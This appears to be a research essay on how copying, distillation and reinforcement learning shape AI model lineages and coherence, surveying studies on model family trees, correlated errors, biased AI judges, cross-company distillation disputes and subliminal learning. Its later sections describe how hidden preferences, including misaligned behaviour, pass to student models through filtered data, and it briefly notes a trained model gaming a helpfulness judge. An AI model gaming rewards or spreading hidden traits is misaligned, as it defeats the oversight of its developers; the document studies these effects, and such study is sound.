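Because DeepSeek's method compares answers only with other answers to the same question, it can train a model to have the same circular preferences as the professor in the money pump. For example, an agent might be trained to choose between job contracts, with rewards from people who share the professor's tastes. They reward A on a question that offers A and B, B on one that offers B and C, and C on one that offers C and A. An agent that gives all the rewarded answers gets a perfect score and will pay to trade in a circle, and more training would only make it do so more reliably.

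Training would discourage trading in a circle if each question were a whole series of trades and the reward depended on what the agent owned at the end. An agent that paid three times to get its original contract back would then score worse than one that stopped. The effect of training therefore depends mainly on whether decisions that could conflict fall within one rewarded task.

DeepSeek's experience shows that a trait can decline during training when the reward leaves it out. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a chain of reasoning. In an experiment with a smaller model, language consistency fell steadily during reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, consistency remained stable, though programming scores fell slightly. Using one language consistently is different from coherence in the sense of having consistent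 preferences.

R1-Zero also got worse at some things as it improved at mathematics. It scored 46.6 on a test of producing answers in a required form, while its base model scored 58.6. Even a reward for the right goal can fail if it measures that goal poorly. When DeepSeek used another model to judge helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming problems.

A better argument for expecting consistency draws on the causes that Huh and colleagues proposed for convergence. A model that must do well on thousands of tasks might find it simpler to learn one set of priorities than a separate habit for each. This could produce coherence that nobody rewarded directly. But the argument holds only if the rewards are consistent. In the contract example, any fixed ranking of A, B and C gives the wrong answer to at least one of the three questions, so training would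 penalize an agent that used one, even though that agent is simpler. Rewards for mathematics avoid this problem because correct answers don't contradict one another, whereas raters' preferences can.

### Students that skip the selection

DeepSeek also produced six smaller models by distillation, fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples prepared with R1. Nobody scored the smaller models' own answers during this training, so the models received the results of R1's reinforcement learning without going through it.

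A distilled model can learn careful checking from samples of its teacher's work, but it has never lost reward for contradicting itself. It may also have learned its teacher's inconsistencies, because it was trained to imitate the teacher's answers whether or not they were consistent with each other. If one laboratory trains a model by reinforcement learning and fifty others distil it, only one of the 51 models on the market has undergone that selection. Copying then determines how widely the effects of the selection spread, which is a serious problem for the claim that copying hardly matters.

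Developers can continue to train a student model after distillation. The experiment on mixed languages used one of DeepSeek's distilled models, and reinforcement learning did change its behaviour. DeepSeek estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning run cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor hour and excluding the cost of the base model. Many companies could afford that, so the importance of training relative to copying depends partly on how many run their own reinforcement learning rather than stopping at distillation.

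### What each view predicts

Coherent systems could become common under any of the four views, so that outcome alone wouldn't be enough to show which view is right. The views' predictions differ more clearly on lineages, distillation and imitation, and on how coherence changes over time.

| Question | Copying spreads coherence | Copying uses up variation | Developers copy apparent success | Training matters more than competition |
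|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many independent lineages remain? | Enough to give competition a choice, or few because more coherent ones have already won | Too few, and too similar, for selection to change much | Often few, so that chance links useless traits to success | The number matters little, because separate lineages become similar anyway |
| What does distillation pass on? | The coherence that made the teacher successful | The teacher's common behaviour, with rare behaviour lost and students more alike | The teacher's faults as well as its strengths, including some that the data don't visibly show | The behaviour in the samples, which the student's later training can change |
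| Does imitation track real performance? | Yes, closely enough for better designs to gain users | At first, but soon there are few differences left to track | Poorly, because developers follow popularity, reputation and luck | It matters little, because each developer's own training shapes performance |
| Are systems growing more coherent? | Yes, especially where customers can notice waste | Only until they match the best remaining lineage | Not steadily, because coherence rises or falls with whichever lineage succeeds | Yes on tasks that reward consistency, with little change elsewhere |

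## How many independent AI lineages remain

If only a few independent lineages remain, selection has little variation to act on, and useless traits are more likely to be associated with success by chance. Researchers can count lineages by descent, tracing which models derive from which others, or by behaviour, checking how often models give the same answers. The two counts can differ because unrelated models may behave alike if their developers used similar data, and counting by descent misses any relationship that nobody recorded.

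### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest count by descent covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, uses the tags in which uploaders name the model they started from. One small tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Of the 18 direct descendants of IBM's model, five are fine-tuned and 13 are quantized, meaning their weights are stored less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own, but the tree still reaches five generations.

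Many of the trees are wide and shallow, although a few lines run to nearly 40 generations. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models two or more rounds of adaptation away from an original. Most fine-tuning improvements therefore seem not to be passed on to later models, as in the earlier example of developers who keep returning to the original base models.

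Laufer and his co-authors treated each model's metadata (its licence, languages, task and other tags) as its DNA, and measured how many terms two models shared, giving more weight to rare terms. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs. But siblings, models fine-tuned from the same parent, were on average more like each other than like the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because two siblings are separated by two sets of mutations and a parent and child by only one.

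Siblings can match each other more often than they match their parent if most of them change in the same way. Suppose 80% of a parent's children drop its other languages and list only English. A child then matches its parent 20% of the time, while two siblings match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If only 20% of the children did this, siblings would still match 68% of the time, but a child would match its parent 80% of the time. If 80% changed, each in a different way, siblings would match only 4% of the time.

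Change is common and mostly runs in one direction. A child model's licence differs from its parent's in 15% of cases, and its task differs in 23%. Of the task changes, 95% fit a single ordering of tasks from earlier to later. In the Price equation, a change that nearly all descendants share belongs to the second term. It moves the average but creates few differences for selection to act on.

These results concern descriptions of models, which may have little to do with how the models behave. Software writes many of the descriptions, and about 30% of derivative models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Two sibling models may therefore have similar descriptions because their developers used the same tool.

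### The base models that developers choose

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, whose weights anyone can download. In February 2026, 69% of new fine-tuned and adapted versions were based on Alibaba's Qwen models, up from 1% in January 2024. The share based on Meta's Llama models fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026.

With these shares, two new derivatives have at least a 49% chance (0.69² + 0.11²) of coming from the same family, and the remaining families can add at most four percentage points. The chance would be about the same if developers split evenly between two families.

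Qwen, however, is more than one lineage. Alibaba publishes it in many sizes, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counts sizes as separate families when each is its own base model. Counting this way gives many more lineages, but they come from one developer and probably share much of their data and training.

Qwen's small models also help explain its popularity. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as six competing developers combined. If developers pick Qwen because it fits their hardware, its level of coherence spreads by hitchhiking, that is, without being selected for itself.

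A lineage can be popular with customers and still leave few descendants, because the models people use most are not always the ones developers build on. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, reports its ten most-used open models each month. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models handled 31% of the text processed by these ten, and Xiaomi's handled 27%.

Leadership among open base models has also changed quickly. European models, mainly from the French company Mistral, accounted for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024. Llama led in the second half of that year, and Qwen has had at least 40% since May 2025. So a market that looks like a monoculture in one month can have a different dominant lineage within a year or so.

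Some of this turnover followed differences in quality. On Arena, a site where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models took the lead in total downloads about seven months later, although cumulative totals always lag behind current downloads. Lambert and Brand think a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choosing an open model tend to pick the best one. This supports the view that copying spreads better designs, at least when Arena's voters can notice the improvement.

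### Developers that train their own models

Lambert and Brand attribute the leading open models to 24 organizations, of which 13 are Chinese, nine American and two European. Their list leaves out companies that publish no weights, such as Anthropic. It may include organizations that built on one another's models or trained on one another's outputs.

The number at the frontier is much smaller. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives a rough estimate that people who consult AI are in practice choosing among three to five major models.

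The number of independent lineages matters for the view that developers copy apparent success, because with fewer lineages, a useless trait tends to correlate more strongly with success by chance. The typical chance correlation is 0.21 across 24 lineages, 0.50 across five and 0.71 across three.

Even developers that train their own models share much of the design. According to Spiro, the major models all use the transformer architecture (the standard design built around attention), training data from the public internet, and fine-tuning with human feedback. Developers also settle on the same sizes. Models with 32 or 70 billion parameters have been standard for years because they suit common hardware. The number of developers is therefore an upper limit on the number of independent designs, and measuring how different the models are requires comparing their behavior.

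### Answers to open-ended requests

Open-ended requests should bring out differences between models, because there is no correct answer for them to agree on. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and described 25 of the models in detail. They used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. They then scored each pair of answers by how closely their lists matched, with 1 being a perfect match.

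Answers from different models had average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

Answers to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2, are a poor baseline because two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format. For a stricter baseline, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median score was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range for different models, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

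Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but 13 other comparisons each appeared at least seven times, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Of the 12 topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers, and changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. The models can therefore give more varied answers than they usually do, but customers who never change the prompt will see little of that variety, so it gives them little to choose between.

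Neither team compared the models with people, but *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) does, using games in which players try to give the same answer as someone else. Pairs of language models succeeded 53% of the time on average, compared with 31% for human subjects. When the goal was to give different answers, all but one pair of models matched less often than when they picked answers with neither goal. How similar two models seem therefore depends partly on the goal they are given.

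### Why shared mistakes are better evidence

Shared correct answers are weak evidence that two models are related, because any two accurate models will often agree. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). Shared mistakes are more informative because there are usually several ways to be wrong. If two models both miss a question with four options and choose among the wrong ones at random, they will pick the same answer only a third of the time.

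In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) applied this test to multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. They also estimated how much agreement rises when two models share a developer or architecture, or when both are more accurate. The last row of the table combines their estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

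| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Increase for the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase for the same architecture | 7.6 points | Not estimated |
| Increase when both models are more accurate | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

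Shared origins predict shared mistakes on both leaderboards. On HELM, which includes many commercial models, accuracy predicts shared mistakes far more strongly than having the same developer does. In a third test, Kim and colleagues compared 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions with human ratings. More accurate models again made more similar errors, while the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

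Competition for accuracy may make separate lineages more alike even if no developer copies another. This fits the view that training matters more than competition, because models that learn the same material well may also learn the same misconceptions.

Shared mistakes can also suggest relationships missing from models' family trees. When Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

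Counting only the chosen answers ignores how confident each model was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compared the probabilities that models give to every option. Their measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the chance that the two models give the same answer, and c_exp is the chance expected of unrelated models with the same accuracy. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

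If two models are each right half the time on four-option questions, they would agree 33% of the time if they were unrelated, so an observed agreement of 60% gives κ = 0.40. If both are right 90% of the time, unrelated models would agree 81% of the time, and an observed agreement of 85% gives only κ = 0.20. The second pair agrees more often but is less alike after adjusting for accuracy. Using this measure, Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

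### AI judges that favour similar models

Developers often use one model to grade others, so a grader's bias toward similar models can affect which ones they keep. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

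One reason, Kim and colleagues point out, is that a judge will mark another model's mistake as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. It will also mark a correct answer as wrong if it would have got the question wrong, so it underrates models better than itself.

If developers use such marks to decide which designs to keep, selection will favour designs that resemble the judge. A lineage with unusual strengths could be dropped before any customer had tried it. Popularity has a similar effect in the earlier conformity example.

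### Forecasts that fail together

Spiro tested whether models from different companies make independent forecasts. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it was about the same after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

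If three forecasters' errors have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts would (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2). Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

The correlation between two forecasters' errors overstates how alike they are, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, on questions that resolve yes half the time. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's guesses add 0.0625, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.8, even though their forecasts are unrelated. Comparing forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and those that resolved no would remove this effect.

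Spiro's stronger evidence of a common fault is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models may have learned some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' errors followed a similar pattern across five subject areas, but five areas are too few to establish that the biases came from people.

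### Hard questions or shared faults

Random wrong answers may also be too weak a baseline for multiple-choice tests. Some questions are harder than others and some wrong options are more plausible, so even unrelated models will tend to miss the same questions and choose the same wrong options.

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones right. Each model's overall accuracy is 60%, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 52% of questions. The true figure is about 77%, because this happens on 90.5% of the easy questions and 62.5% of the hard ones. An analyst could mistake the extra 25 points for a sign of copying.

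Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty to the baseline with a standard model from educational testing:

P(correct) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i).

Here θ_j is the ability of model j, d_i is how easy item i is, a_i is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The baseline treated each answer option as a separate item, so it also allowed for tempting wrong answers. The surplus agreement is the correlation left after subtracting these predictions from the models' actual responses. On HELM, most of the surplus agreement disappeared under this baseline, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

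The HELM models may be largely independent, or they may be so alike that the baseline attributes their shared errors to the difficulty of the questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarity became visible only as the researchers added models from other developers. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming a connection between models.

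The result is clearer for the Hugging Face leaderboard, where 451 models, most of them open, fell into two groups. These groups corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects, so a model's descent does seem to affect its behaviour.

Any test of whether copying made models similar must allow for how hard the questions are. This adjustment matters less for judging how much selection can do. If every model fails on the same questions because they are hard, a customer still can't find one that does better.

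### Similar answers and different coherence

None of these studies measures coherence, and models can give similar answers while differing in coherence. Suppose one agent ranks the professor's three job contracts A, B, C from best to worst, and another has the professor's circular preferences. Both choose A over B and B over C, but the first chooses A over C and the second chooses C over A. If they gave the same answers to 999 other questions, a similarity test would find them almost identical, but only the second could be led to pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the contract it started with.

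A third agent that ranks the contracts C, B, A would disagree with the first on every pair but be just as coherent. Counting behaviourally distinct models is therefore a poor way to estimate how much variation in coherence remains. Descent is a somewhat better guide to the number of separate chances for coherence to differ, because a fine-tuned model can inherit its base model's habits of choice along with its knowledge.

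### What the monoculture literature adds

Most research on algorithmic monoculture is about how people are affected when many institutions judge them with the same algorithm. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, trace the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each employer or lender and still leave society worse off, because they all then make the same mistakes. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues measured how often systems built from shared components reject the same people, and found some evidence that sharing components makes this more common.

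Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual objection to employers sharing an algorithm, that it shuts more people out, is mistaken. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one either way. This argument is about the supply of jobs and has no direct counterpart in selection among AI systems.

AI systems built on the same base model can all fail at once. If three unrelated purchasing agents each have a 20% chance of some fault, the chance that all three have it is 0.8%. If they inherit the fault or its absence from one base model, the chance is 20%, and a customer can't escape the fault by switching between them. Cohen and colleagues show that training several models on the same data helps only when the fault comes from randomness in training. If the data lack the necessary examples, all the models can fail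 together, and only more data will help.

Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each choose a language model at random to rank applicants and then interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each firm had ranked applicants at random instead, only 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got none, and five or six firms would have been enough to leave out about 20%. Some of this agreement between models is reasonable, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere.

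Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over untested ones. Of the points in this literature, this one bears most directly on selection, because a new design can't spread until someone tries it. They reply that one algorithm could combine many different ones and do at least as well as using them separately, though they are unsure whether this is practical. Similarly, even a very small number of AI developers could keep trying new designs if each maintained several and gave the unfamiliar ones to some of its customers.

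## What distillation passes from one model to another

Family trees of models record only reused weights, so they can miss links created by distillation. The effect of distillation on selection depends on what the student inherits. A student that picked up only the skills its developer wanted would spread the teacher's strengths, but if it also picked up unnoticed habits, it would spread those too.

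### Three ways to distil a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Distillation methods differ in whether the student learns from the drawn tokens or from the probabilities, and in whether the teacher or the student writes the text.

In hard-label distillation, the developer gives the teacher a set of prompts, discards the poor answers and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. The loss on each token is −log p_S, where p_S is the student's probability for the teacher's token. If that probability is 25%, the loss is 1.39, and it falls to 0.69 once training raises the probability to 50%. This method needs only the teacher's text, so it also works on a competitor's model.

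Soft-label distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch at one position is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(v) log[p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero only if the two models agree completely. If the teacher gives some token a probability of 1%, the student can learn this from a single position, whereas a student that sees only text would need about a hundred samples from the same point to meet the token once. But the developer needs the teacher's probabilities, and usually has all of them only for its own models and for those whose weights are public.

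In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher grades. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave the student the first 64 tokens of a document and had it write a continuation. The teacher, whose weights stayed fixed, then computed its own probabilities at each position of that continuation, and training moved the student toward them. The loss is an average over the N tokens that the student wrote:

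L = (1/N) Σ D_KL(p_S ‖ p_T).

A student trained only on its teacher's text never practises continuing from its own mistakes, but here it does.

Teacher and student have changed places in this formula, and the order matters. Suppose a purchasing agent picks supplier A about half the time and supplier B the other half, for no good reason, and almost never picks C. Two students imitate it:

| | A | B | C | D_KL(p_T ‖ p_S) | D_KL(p_S ‖ p_T) |
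|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49% | 1% | | |
| Student that settles on A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Student that spreads its choices | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.35 | 0.89 |

The first version of the divergence heavily penalizes a student for leaving out something the teacher often does, so it favours the student that spreads its choices. The reversed version heavily penalizes doing what the teacher almost never does, so it favours the student that settles on A. A developer who uses the reversed version could therefore get a student that chooses more consistently than its teacher, although it might still settle on A for one wording of a question and on B for another.

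### Claims about distillation between competitors

The public figures on how much competitors distil one another's models come from parties with a stake in the dispute. In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. For comparison, DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 used 800,000 samples.

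The number of exchanges doesn't show how much of Claude's behaviour the student models acquired. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns to produce answers that Claude would grade highly, even if it doesn't write like Claude.

Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, the model's traits could start to spread before customers had properly compared it with others.

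In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

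The claim about Alibaba matters most for counting lineages, because about two-thirds of new open derivatives build on its Qwen models. If Alibaba trained Qwen on answers from Claude and GPT-5, as the agencies allege, thousands of models that inherit Qwen's weights also carry some behaviour from American models.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek might have used it for later updates to its models, which would explain why GPT-5 is on the list but not the dates given. This possible error doesn't refute the broader accusation, but it is a reason to treat the list with caution.

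Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, the ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Four of the accused companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

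Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper's claim that copying also went in the other direction, with the American company Thinking Machines using several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The US agencies say Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. If both claims are true and K2.5 kept some of K2's behaviour, a habit could have passed from an American model to a Chinese one and then to another American one.

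Both governments thus accept that developers distil one another's models. They disagree about how much Chinese companies do this and whether it is legitimate, but its legitimacy does not affect how similar the resulting models are.

### Barriers to copying

Developers may find it harder to copy models in future. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Reasoning tokens are the text in which Claude works through a problem before answering. The figure comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

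Effective barriers could preserve some of the variation that copying would otherwise remove. If each new system takes a share b of its traits from the population average and the rest from its predecessor, a fraction (1 − b)² of the variance survives each round. With b = 0.5, as in the earlier example of partial copying, a quarter survives. If barriers cut b by 90%, to 0.05, about 90% would survive, and selection would have far more variation to act on in the next round.

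That calculation assumes that inherited behaviour falls in proportion to the data, which may be wrong, since a model can learn a good deal from a small amount of well-chosen text. A developer that loses access to Claude may also turn to an open model instead of doing its own research. If many developers turned to the same one, the barriers would replace several teachers with one and reduce variation.

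The US agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would deliberately add copying errors. The copies would differ more from the original, but mostly by being worse.

### From copied style to copied skill

Early imitation models copied style better than accuracy. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters found the results competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the imitators had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data hardly covered. The raters hadn't noticed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style without its accuracy. A developer who used those ratings to choose what to copy next would have been relying on apparent success.

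Distilled reasoning models later did much better on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. A Qwen base model of the same size reached 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning instead. R1's samples contained worked solutions, so the student could learn the steps as well as the answers. These scores don't contradict the 2023 result, because the distillation data covered mathematics heavily.

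Distillation can raise a student's score even when the teacher knows no more than the student. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model write out solutions to school mathematics problems, removed those with wrong final answers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 61.2%. Since the teacher was no stronger than the student, the gain must have come from the filtering and from practice at writing out solutions. In such cases, the developer selects by filtering, and distillation passes on the result.

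### Traits that the data don't show

A student can also inherit preferences that no reader would find in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it named owls more often than before. They got similar results when the training data was code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour.

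The effect holds up in independent tests but varies widely. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. Qwen students trained on ordinary numbers gave Donald Trump as their answer about 0.06% of the time, compared with about 78% for those trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for him. But for some animals the effect reversed, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for them.

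Inspecting the data would not have revealed much. In one test by van der Weijden and colleagues, a simple classifier could barely tell numbers written by a teacher with a preference from numbers written by one without. With animal preferences, the training also reduced the share of Qwen's answers that simply named an animal, as the question asked, from about 99% to about 50%. A hidden trait can therefore make a student less reliable in ways that have little to do with the trait.

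Yanagisawa and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in data closer to what developers use. Their teacher models solved mathematics problems while instructed to love a particular animal, and the researchers removed every solution that mentioned it. Training on the remaining solutions raised the probability that a student named the animal by 3.3 percentage points on average across five open models, and by 13.3 points in Gemma. The students also got better at mathematics, so the same training passed on both the preference and a useful skill.

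### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student and teacher that start from the same weights. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose training has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T from the shared starting point. For a given input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ_T, where J is a matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student's training tries to close that gap. If the loss is half the squared difference in outputs, one step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

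Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T.

Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the teacher's shift affects its outputs at all. The derivation doesn't depend on the subject of the input, so training on lists of numbers can move the student closer, just as training on sentences about owls can. If the student started from different weights, its J would describe a different network, and most of the gap in outputs would be unrelated to the teacher's new preference. There would then be no particular reason to expect the step to bring the student closer to that preference.

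The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a full training run on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher and student started from the same weights. The teacher learned to read digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student could then identify about 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

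At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that training took with the direction that would have improved digit reading. The two agreed slightly at about 78% of steps. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.0075. When the researchers removed this small shared component, the student learned the spare outputs just as well but read digits no better than chance. The student had therefore learned to read digits from this small component, which added up over many steps.

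### Steering vectors

The theorem explains why a student moves toward its teacher but not how a fondness for owls gets into a list of numbers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism. As a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what the model has computed so far. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to these activations. Blank and colleagues calculated the teacher's vector as

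v = average of [activations with "You love cats" − activations with a neutral instruction].

Adding v to every computation affects everything the model writes. It makes the model more likely to name cats as its favourite animal and also changes which numbers it tends to pick. A student can learn to reproduce those numbers by acquiring a similar vector, which also makes the student more likely to name cats.

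Several experiments support this account. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference. A teacher with v added passed the preference on even without an instruction about cats. Undoing the student's change along its learned vector removed more than half of the behaviour it had picked up. The account also predicts which preferences will fail to spread. Among the 16 animals tested with Qwen, steering had no effect for four, including raccoons and frogs, and students picked up none of those four preferences.

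Models with different bases represent the same idea as different directions in their activations, which would explain why hidden traits rarely pass between them. In tests by Blank and colleagues, a steering vector usually helped a model predict text that the same model had written under the same preference. But when OLMo, an open American model, was steered with its own vectors, it became worse at predicting Qwen's number lists. Huh and colleagues argue that capable models increasingly agree about which things are similar, but the models may still encode those similarities in incompatible ways.

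### From one base model to another

Tang and colleagues directly tested how much a shared origin matters. They used Pythia, a family of small open models that includes versions trained on the same data in a different order, some from the same initial weights and some from different ones. They also trained two models that shared the data order but not the initial weights. In the hard-label experiments, teachers that preferred a particular animal wrote number sequences, and students trained on the filtered sequences. They trained thousands of students under varied settings and counted how many gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

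| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
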